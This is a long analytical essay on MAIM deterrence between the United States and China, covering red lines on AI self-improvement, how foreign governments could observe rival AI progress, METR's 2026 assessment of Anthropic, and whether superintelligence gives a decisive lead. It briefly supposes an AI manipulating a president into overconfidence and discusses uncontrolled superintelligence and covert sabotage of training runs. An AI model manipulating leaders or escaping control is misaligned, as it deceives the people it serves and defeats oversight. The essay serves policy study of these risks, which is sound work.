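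Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the recursion is a useful red line because disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were autonomously designing the next generation. They are probably right about that case, at least for governments that share their view of the danger. But it does not settle where the boundary lies, and most of the trouble will come from projects that only partly resemble it. They also argue that if the recursion proves too close to superintelligence to be a workable line, inspections and other transparency measures would let states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. This alternative depends heavily on securing those inspections.

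### The circularity objection

According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of a maiming attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spying alone when it decides whether to attack. Abecassis finds this circular. A threat to attack a rival that crosses the line works only if the state making it can tell when that happens. To tell, the state needs the inspections that the threat was supposed to produce.

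The only solution he sees is to threaten things a state can find without inspections, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He does not much like this option, because governments have good reason to resist what amounts to blackmail, and anything they revealed under pressure would need careful checking.

A government could break the circle less drastically by announcing that it will attack any very large AI project that refuses inspection. It can observe a refusal without inspecting anything. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they treat a rival's dismissal of demands for transparency as confirmation of its belligerent intentions.

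Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. When METR investigated how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and said it did so to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If an American company keeps such material from the American public, an American refusal to show it to Chinese inspectors would be little evidence of a bid for dominance. Compliance with a threat against secrecy is easy to monitor, but the threat will often apply to commercial secrecy, and a rival may doubt that anybody would start a war over that.

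Abecassis's objection is strongest against a government that starts with no information. Intelligence agencies start with some, which could support a limited threat, and that threat might win partial access. How well this process could start depends on what a government can see from outside.

### What a foreign government can see

Observers can raise an alarm about a threat that does not exist (a false positive, in Arnold's terms) or fail to raise one about a real threat (a false negative).

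Even good intelligence can produce more false alarms than correct ones when real threats are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and that an agency's warning signs appear in 90 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, the 50 real bids would set off 45 alarms and the 950 others would set off 95. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 percent, would be correct. In the earlier model, that is still enough to justify attacking when the window is about to close completely. The agency could demand stronger signs before raising an alarm, but it would miss more real bids.

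Arnold's four observability problems are reasons to expect errors of both kinds. One problem is that the easiest things to count are poor measures of progress. Satellites and trade records can reveal datacenters, chips and total computing power, but much less about new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning more from less data, which can matter as much.

His example is DeepSeek-R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies used for their frontier models, and attributed this partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. *The Cipher Brief*, an outlet that covers intelligence, inferred that American agencies had done no more than initial research on the company's work.

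The surprise over R1 was only a modest intelligence failure, because R1 gave China no decisive capability and Washington learned of it when DeepSeek published it. A state making a bid for dominance would have strong reason not to publish. The surprise is better evidence that proxies are unreliable. Export records might have given a roughly accurate count of DeepSeek's chips, but anyone who inferred its progress from that count could still have been misled.

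METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A foreign analyst who tracked only Anthropic's chips could have counted them correctly and still missed the acceleration. The same problem affects the red lines Abecassis prefers, which would limit chip fabrication and large concentrations of computing power. Those lines are far easier to monitor than a recursion, but better algorithms would let a developer do more without crossing them, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

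Arnold also doubts that observers could keep up with a sudden breakthrough. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence lasting minutes, hours or days. Abecassis also finds it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time.

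*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives this reply some support. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but he thinks an accelerating run to superintelligence is far from inevitable, partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments may slow AI-run research. However, those months help a government only if it notices when they begin. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic estimating how much AI was speeding up its research. At ten times the ordinary pace, about two years of progress would happen in eleven weeks, and a foreign agency would have to make its estimate from outside the company.

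The third problem is the number of places to watch. In August 2025 Arnold counted at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, many of them with several sites, and more in allied countries. Frontier training still needs enormous datacenters, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, so an intelligence agency can probably find the main sites, but it will have more trouble learning which laboratory has had the important idea.

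Arnold thinks China could tell more easily than the United States whether its rival had crossed the line, because security at Western laboratories is lax and open societies limit what their counterintelligence services may do. Leading Chinese firms release many of their models openly, which helps American analysts, but their unreleased work is harder to reach. If he is right, Washington would be more likely than Beijing to act on guesses, even though American companies have the stronger models.

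Arnold's last problem is that spying can itself provoke a crisis. An agent who copies a laboratory's files to check whether it has crossed a red line has also stolen what another country needs to catch up. The victim cannot easily tell which purpose the thief had, and may not care. Each side also has an incentive to understate its progress to avoid sabotage. If the other discovers the deception, it will trust later reassurances less, including true ones. During the Cold War the superpowers came to tolerate some mutual spying for the sake of stability, although botched missions sometimes nearly caused dangerous escalations. Arnold leaves open whether AI rivals would do the same.

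Hendrycks and Khoja blame such problems on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. They are right about the poor visibility, but under MAIM governments are supposed to act on what they see once a rival crosses a threshold, in some cases with force. Unclear information does more damage when a government uses it to decide whether to attack than when it uses it to decide whether to spend more on research.

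### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that if uncertainty is the problem, it might be better to get through the uncertain period quickly. She thinks the arrival of AGI is less dangerous than the "pre-AGI zone", a long interim in which everyone expects transformative AI and nobody knows how close anyone else is. She draws on the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. One state's precautions make another feel less safe, and the effect is worst when neither can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. She notes that Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other from 1945 to 1962 and went through repeated crises. AI is harder to assess than a nuclear arsenal, because an observer can count missiles but can't measure progress hidden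 in code and data.

Kreps also argues that fast, visible development would shorten the dangerous interim, and that AGI could then help governments avoid misunderstandings by simulating how a rival would react to a sanction or a blockade. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers the speed of the race dangerous in itself, because competitors cut corners on safety and events move too fast for the people who are supposed to manage them.

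Her diagnosis is more convincing than her remedy. The remedy assumes moderate transparency, with governments able to observe benchmark results, the scale of training and similar signals. That much information would also make a slow race less ambiguous, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from speed. Since she wrote, AI progress has sped up, but it has also become harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November 2026 update. A fast race may therefore shorten the interim but make rivals' progress harder to judge during it.

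### Can a vague red line deter?

Governments may not need to know exactly where the line is. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that precise red lines, announced in advance, are only one way to shape a rival's sense of risk. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Laws also constrain people with vague words such as "reasonable", and Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which avoids such words, particularly fragile. They accept that a line can be too vague, and think that threatening to attack a rival when it reaches "AGI" would have little effect. But they expect states to start with ambiguous lines and clarify them through continual talks.

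In the cyberattack example, an attacker does not know how Washington will respond, but both governments will know whether the power grid has failed. With a recursion, the government making the threat may not know whether the forbidden act has happened. Vagueness about the response can make a racer more cautious, but it does not help the threatening government decide whether the evidence about a particular project justifies an attack. The legal comparison has a similar gap, because a court applies the word "reasonable" after hearing evidence from both sides, and no court would hear a dispute between two AI powers.

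Vagueness can also weaken deterrence, because a threat of attack restrains a state only if holding back makes the attack less likely. In another invented example, a state that races gains 60 if nobody attacks it. If it is attacked, it gains nothing and loses 100. A state that holds back gains nothing, and it still loses 100 if a rival mistakes its ordinary AI industry for a bid for dominance and attacks.

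| Chance of attack if the state races | Chance of attack if it holds back | Expected result of racing | Expected result of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −84 | −10 |
| 60% | 40% | −36 | −40 |

In the first row, the rival sees well, and holding back is much the better choice. In the second row, the rival sees badly, and the state does slightly better to race. The attack is as damaging as before, but holding back is now almost as dangerous as racing. A deliberately vague line could have the same effect on a government that cannot find out what it must avoid to be safe.

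Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail to produce a shared understanding, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." A mild attack could in principle send that message, but only if the victim notices the attack, has some idea who is behind it, and works out which of its activities provoked it. Covert sabotage is often meant to look like bad luck, and engineers whose training run keeps failing may spend months looking for a bug. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution. That may be true of slowing a project down, but anonymous sabotage is a poor way to tell a particular government that it has gone too far.

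The attacker could solve this by sending a private explanation along with the sabotage, but it would then give up deniability, one of the main attractions of the lower rungs. Mild escalation probably works best as a signal when the attacker has already described the line and the victim knows it has come close. The signal then confirms an understanding the two sides largely share, rather than having to repair one that has failed.

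### Approaching the line by degrees

When most of these arguments appeared in 2025, fully automated AI research was a forecast. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading companies. Anthropic has reported that the amount of code its typical engineer merged each day was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when the company's model Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, reaching eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. For a foreign observer, the shape of this increase matters as much as its size, because no point on the curve clearly marks a shift from assistance to automation.

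METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how hard this is to judge even from inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August to October a small team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure what to make of it.

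Anthropic's written threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" provides a real line to test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out its two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause. This threshold is lower than recursive self-improvement, since people may still direct the work.

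Informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company's public report in August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering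 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote for herself and had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

This dispute involved no spying, and Anthropic had written the threshold itself. If the company, its evaluators and an expert reader reached different answers over a factor of 1.97, two hostile governments are unlikely to agree on whether research has become "fully" autonomous. Disagreement between governments also has greater consequences, whereas a company that doubts whether it has met its own threshold can commission another review.

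Outsiders know less, partly because the strongest models are not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The steady acceleration appears once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, which is closely related to the intelligence recursion.) An intelligence service with no source inside the company would therefore tend to miss that a rival had crossed the line. One that knew strong secret models existed, but not how strong they were, might instead assume the worst.

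None of this amounts to an intelligence recursion, and some evidence suggests that full autonomy is still some way off. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the tests behind METR's November update, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and choosing what to research next is not one of those tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, benchmark trends imply AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observes in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google observes. A rival that judged by the benchmarks might therefore think the line much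 closer than a rival that had stolen the internal figures would.

Agreeing on a particular score as the limit would not settle when a rival had crossed it. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that the growth rate barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, as they did in METR's original chart, a factor of 2.3 equals nearly five months of growth. Two governments could therefore agree on a limit and still, in good faith, date its crossing almost ten months apart if one overestimated the horizons and the other underestimated them.

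The recursion line seems to be getting closer gradually, as Abecassis predicted. The evidence comes largely from one company and from tasks with clear answers, and it doesn't rule out that the last steps will be abrupt. If they are gradual, a rival will see no single event to respond to. It will have to choose when to respond, and the other side will probably say that it chose too early.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

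AI companies have recently debated whether a number could serve as a limit. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

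Developers measure a model's loss, or prediction error, after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

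Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. A perplexity limit would also be easy to state in a treaty or a threat. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that when OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea on 30 November, they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to anyone who broke the rules.

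Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Developers can also shift the loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. Finally, a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

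oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page, reports his figures, which are evidence of the first drawback. The capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, and a higher score is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores well below o3 on the index, so the two measures rank these two models in opposite order. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale like a thermometer's, on which each degree means the same amount. A red line only has to separate models above it from models below it, but these figures suggest that perplexity cannot reliably do even that.

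The score has also been a poor guide to progress over time. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A government watching the score would have seen a clear drop only for the larger GPT-4.5, even as the models became far more capable. Mowshowitz still considers the score useful, and it has recently begun to fall again, so it may work as one warning sign among several.

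Pachocki intended the measure for companies restraining themselves, and a foreign government would face further obstacles. OpenAI calculates its loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the values. A rival state would need the pretrained model to compute either score, so it would have to trust the developer or steal the model. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how much AI is speeding up AI research, and The Rupture Brief reports that he also wants outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories. Anthropic can invite METR to do this, but China could get the same access only if Washington agreed. This returns to Abecassis's question of how a state can win inspections before it knows enough to make a threat.

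## Would the first to build superintelligence gain a decisive lead?

Even a government that knew exactly how far its rival's project had progressed would have to judge what the rival could do with the result. In the closing-window model, this judgement affects both *p*, the chance that the project will give the rival decisive capability, and *L*, the loss if it does. A project can succeed technically and still leave its owner unable to dominate anyone. If the country that comes second loses only some export markets and some prestige, even an attack with few drawbacks is hardly worthwhile.

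### How a lead of months could become a lead of years

A country could turn a small head start into a decisive lead if AI sped up its research enough. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead of China and begins an intelligence recursion that makes its research ten times faster, the figure that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use. When China reaches the same point six months later, the United States is ahead by what would have been five years of progress at the old pace. If the recursion only doubles the speed of research, the United States is ahead by one year of progress. Much of the dispute about decisive leads is therefore about how much the recursion would speed up research.

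Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essays popularised the idea, expects the first to build superintelligence to gain a large advantage. He writes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the lead would be decisive only if superintelligence produced an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If AI spread through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage.

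The next step in the argument is from research to weapons, where Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about the pace of invention. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), shows how that pace could threaten a nuclear deterrent. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at today's pace. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, submarine detection would already be fifty years beyond the level its designers had to expect at the end of its life.

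This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it concerns only scientific knowledge; someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. The multiplier is also the least supported part of the argument. A 2026 review from the Institute for Progress finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but describes the effect on the pace of AI capabilities as less understood.

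### What it would take to undo nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI could free its owner from nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a strike that destroyed an enemy's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them, or a defence that stopped practically all of them. He thinks neither is likely.

A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people have to perform as intended on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. An air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators can learn from running it every day. Fearon cannot see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success for a strike that happens once and depends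 on so many uncertain steps.

The defender can also make the problem harder with cheap decoys, each of which adds to the data the attacker must sort. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining readings from so many sensors may be computationally intractable however good the computer is. If the oceans did become transparent, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces cannot follow. A cyberattack might disable the command system, but only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Governments can guard against such an attack by isolating command systems more rigorously from outside networks and by using printed tables of random codes.

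Fearon considers a perfect defence even harder. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and bombs can be delivered without missiles. American missile defence appears to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities along drug-trafficking routes. Fearon concedes that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat all these measures, but adds that nuclear weapons might then not be among the five most serious problems.

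Fearon's argument against a *reliable* escape from deterrence is strong, but it is weaker on timing. States have not yet adopted many of the remedies he lists, and a fast recursion might leave a country with only the forces it had when the recursion began. Some of these remedies would also make a crisis more dangerous. For example, a government that discovered a rival's nuclear device hidden in one of its ports would have good reason to think war was close. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could themselves increase risk.

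His argument also does little to reassure a frightened rival government. An American president with a superintelligence should hesitate to try a disarming strike, because nobody can test one. But a Chinese leader cannot know how likely the president thinks a strike is to succeed, and cannot rule out that a very persuasive AI has made the president overconfident.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, challenge Fearon's more basic doubt that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot, by hypothesis, conceive of. They argue that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable, and give viruses before modern medicine as an example. They add that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

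A counterargument in Fearon's chapter is that if AI might do anything the laws of physics permit, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it immediately, everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get such powers first would also make little sense, because no country could trust its own leaders with them. Rendall and colleagues are right that ignorance is no reason to put the chance of a decisive lead at zero, but it is no reason to put it near one either. A government deciding whether to risk a nuclear war needs at least a rough estimate of that chance.

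Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that become threats in their own right. A government could accept everything he says about missiles and still want the project stopped if it feared an uncontrolled superintelligence more than one under American control.

### Leads that fall short of conquest

Fearon argues that economic and military superiority gives a state little power over a nuclear rival, and he uses North Korea as an example. It has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its huge arsenal, has not been able to stop its nuclear programme. He compares a conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war,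 so a weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. Even a state whose economy grew explosively because of AI therefore could not march into the capital of a nuclear rival.

North Korea's example might not reassure leaders in Beijing. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treats China as almost totally disempowered if either the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. A nuclear arsenal protects a country against invasion much better than it protects its great-power status. It is also unclear whether an early lead would permanently deprive rivals of that status. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing advantages, and says AGI could produce either.

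Fear of losing rank is probably a weaker motive for attack than fear of conquest. Soviet leaders had an intact nuclear arsenal, but they did not start a war with the United States to stop their country from losing its superpower status and then breaking up. In the closing-window model, a threat to rank means a smaller *L*, which might justify hacking but not missile strikes.

Delaney makes a related distinction between a decisive advantage and what he calls an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage can be almost certain of getting its way against any adversary, but might suffer serious harm in the process. With an overwhelming advantage, the harm would be negligible. If a few Chinese missiles could survive, the United States might be able to bring down the Chinese government but decide that doing so was not worth the risk to American cities. Delaney does not think China would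 rely on such restraint, because the United States has sometimes pursued regime change and most countries will take large risks to protect their sovereignty.

Whether any country gains a decisive advantage depends on how far apart the competitors are. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the gap would become wide. The United States had kept a lead since 2022, but capabilities were advancing at a manageable pace and China was only about six months behind. They also thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, because a model is a set of files. However, Delaney notes that China has fewer chips and might not be able to compete even with the same model.

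A reply posted beneath their article in defence of *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts part of this. If the gap were certain to stay small until superintelligence, both sides would have less reason to attack. But the writer warns that once research accelerates, a lead of a short time can become a large lead in capability, as with the six-month lead. The closeness of the two countries in 2025 is therefore less conclusive than Wildeford and Delaney suggest. The reply also classes stealing a model as a kind of maiming attack, because theft narrows the gap between the two states. Theft could well be the most attractive kind, since it helps the thief as well as limiting the victim's advantage.

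Mazarr's expectation of a thousand uneven steps depends on a low multiplier. If he is right, a laggard has time to copy each advance before the next one makes it useless, and no single month of delay decides the outcome. Delaney's review suggests that China would attack only if progress were fast enough to give the United States a decisive lead, but slow enough for China to notice in time. A takeoff lasting months to years would give China both a reason to attack and time to do so, yet Hendrycks and Khoja find that duration reassuring.

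### Why a false belief is enough

Nobody can settle the dispute about decisive leads in advance, and governments will act before it is settled. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends less on the actual consequences of reaching AGI than on what decision-makers believe those consequences will be. A leader who wrongly expects a rival to become invincible has the same motive to attack as one who is right. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, was a preventive war against weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a real threat because they think the technology is harmless.

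In the closing-window model, the decision to attack can depend on how likely a leader thinks superintelligence is to be decisive. Suppose that two Chinese leaders receive the same intelligence about an American project, and both see a 60 percent chance that it will produce superintelligence if nobody stops it. The first accepts Fearon's argument and thinks that superintelligence has only a 20 percent chance of giving its owner decisive capability. For this leader *p* is 12 percent, which is too low to justify an attack costing 20 even if the chance to attack is about to disappear. The second has read Aschenbrenner and puts the chance of decisive capability at 80 percent, so *p* is 48 percent. That is high enough to justify the same attack if waiting would cut its chance of success from 0.7 to 0.3.

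Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a rival's AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who saw AGI as giving a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

The framework of Burdette and Demelash puts belief at the centre. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025):

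1. The shift in the balance of power that a state expects.
2. How well the available ways of preventing that shift would work.
3. What they would cost.
4. Whether the state thinks that conflict with its rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The first three correspond roughly to *L*, to the chances of success *s*₀ and *s*₁, and to *C*. The fourth is easy to overlook. A state can feel no pressure to attack a friendly neighbour that grows much stronger, because it does not expect the neighbour to use that strength against it.

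The variables also apply to older preventive wars. The German leaders who feared Russia's growth in 1914 also thought they could still win, accepted the likely losses, and believed a war with Russia was coming anyway. Burdette and Demelash seem to allude to 1914 when they write that leaders facing a decisive AI shift "might roll the iron dice", an image the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, used as his country went to war.

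The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that an attack is more likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the pressure to attack falls, because a country that is behind can expect to catch up.

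The same conditions explain why they think war is unlikely in absolute terms. To start a war, leaders have to believe that the shift will be decisive and irreversible, that it will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force can prevent it. They must also believe that they can avoid a general war, which might bring the destruction they were trying to escape. That last belief is especially hard to hold when both states have nuclear weapons. Leaders can more easily believe that covert sabotage will not lead to general war than that a missile strike will not, so the low probability of war is weaker evidence that sabotage and other actions low on the escalation ladder are unlikely.

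Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity, and they think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This does not fully reassure them, because the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

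Clark sees a trap in these findings. Keeping political leaders ignorant of what AI may do seems irresponsible, but leaders who come to believe in its power are more likely to consider an attack. This is a particular problem for MAIM, because China cannot deter an American bid for superintelligence unless Washington thinks that China fears the result enough to act. MAIM therefore works best when both governments hold the belief that makes preventive attack most tempting. Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race among the policies a supporter of MAIM might adopt. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the belief is true and that governments will reach it without help, in which case openness would do little harm. But if Fearon is right, the belief is false, and the campaign to establish MAIM could start a war by spreading it.

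### How many things have to be true

A decisive lead, or a belief in one, is only the first part of the argument that threats of sabotage will hold back a race. Delaney separates three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
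| China will then carry out maiming attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

These probabilities multiply to roughly 25 percent. Delaney reads this as the chance that MAIM accurately describes what will happen, with AI development slowed by at least six months and possibly much longer.

The danger of early attack depends more on whether the first two claims hold than on whether all three do, and the estimated chance that both hold is 42 percent. That includes about 17 percent in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Not all of these cases would become wars, but they include the worst outcomes. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and he says that the claims affect one another. For example, China may be less willing to attack if it expects a strong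 American response.

His review also gives reasons a sceptic could use to lower the numbers. More influential people in China than in America doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, which could leave Beijing unprepared if they do. China may count on catching up quickly. Missile strikes on civilian datacenters are far outside accepted behaviour between states, though cyberattacks are not. But he points out that strategic ideas can change fast, given that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

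### What American and Chinese officials were saying in 2026

Donald Trump has often spoken as though the race has a single winner. IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) quotes him saying in a July 2026 television interview that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race". In September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

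It is unclear what Trump thinks the winner would gain. IANS paraphrased his July remark as "a decisive global advantage", which is stronger than the words it quoted. In the same interview, he compared AI with the internet and talked about electricity for datacenters, which suggests he had in mind commercial and technological leadership at least as much as the power to disarm China. His government's actions are hard to reconcile with a firm belief in a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions.

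Chinese officials have publicly rejected the idea of a race. In June, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security, her colleague Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

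An essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, is more informative, because his ministry would help to assess American projects. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes his main worries as threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, followed by cyberthreats that would make sensitive data easier to harvest. The essay does not mention human extinction. Chen may also worry about American superintelligence, but he did not make that his public theme.

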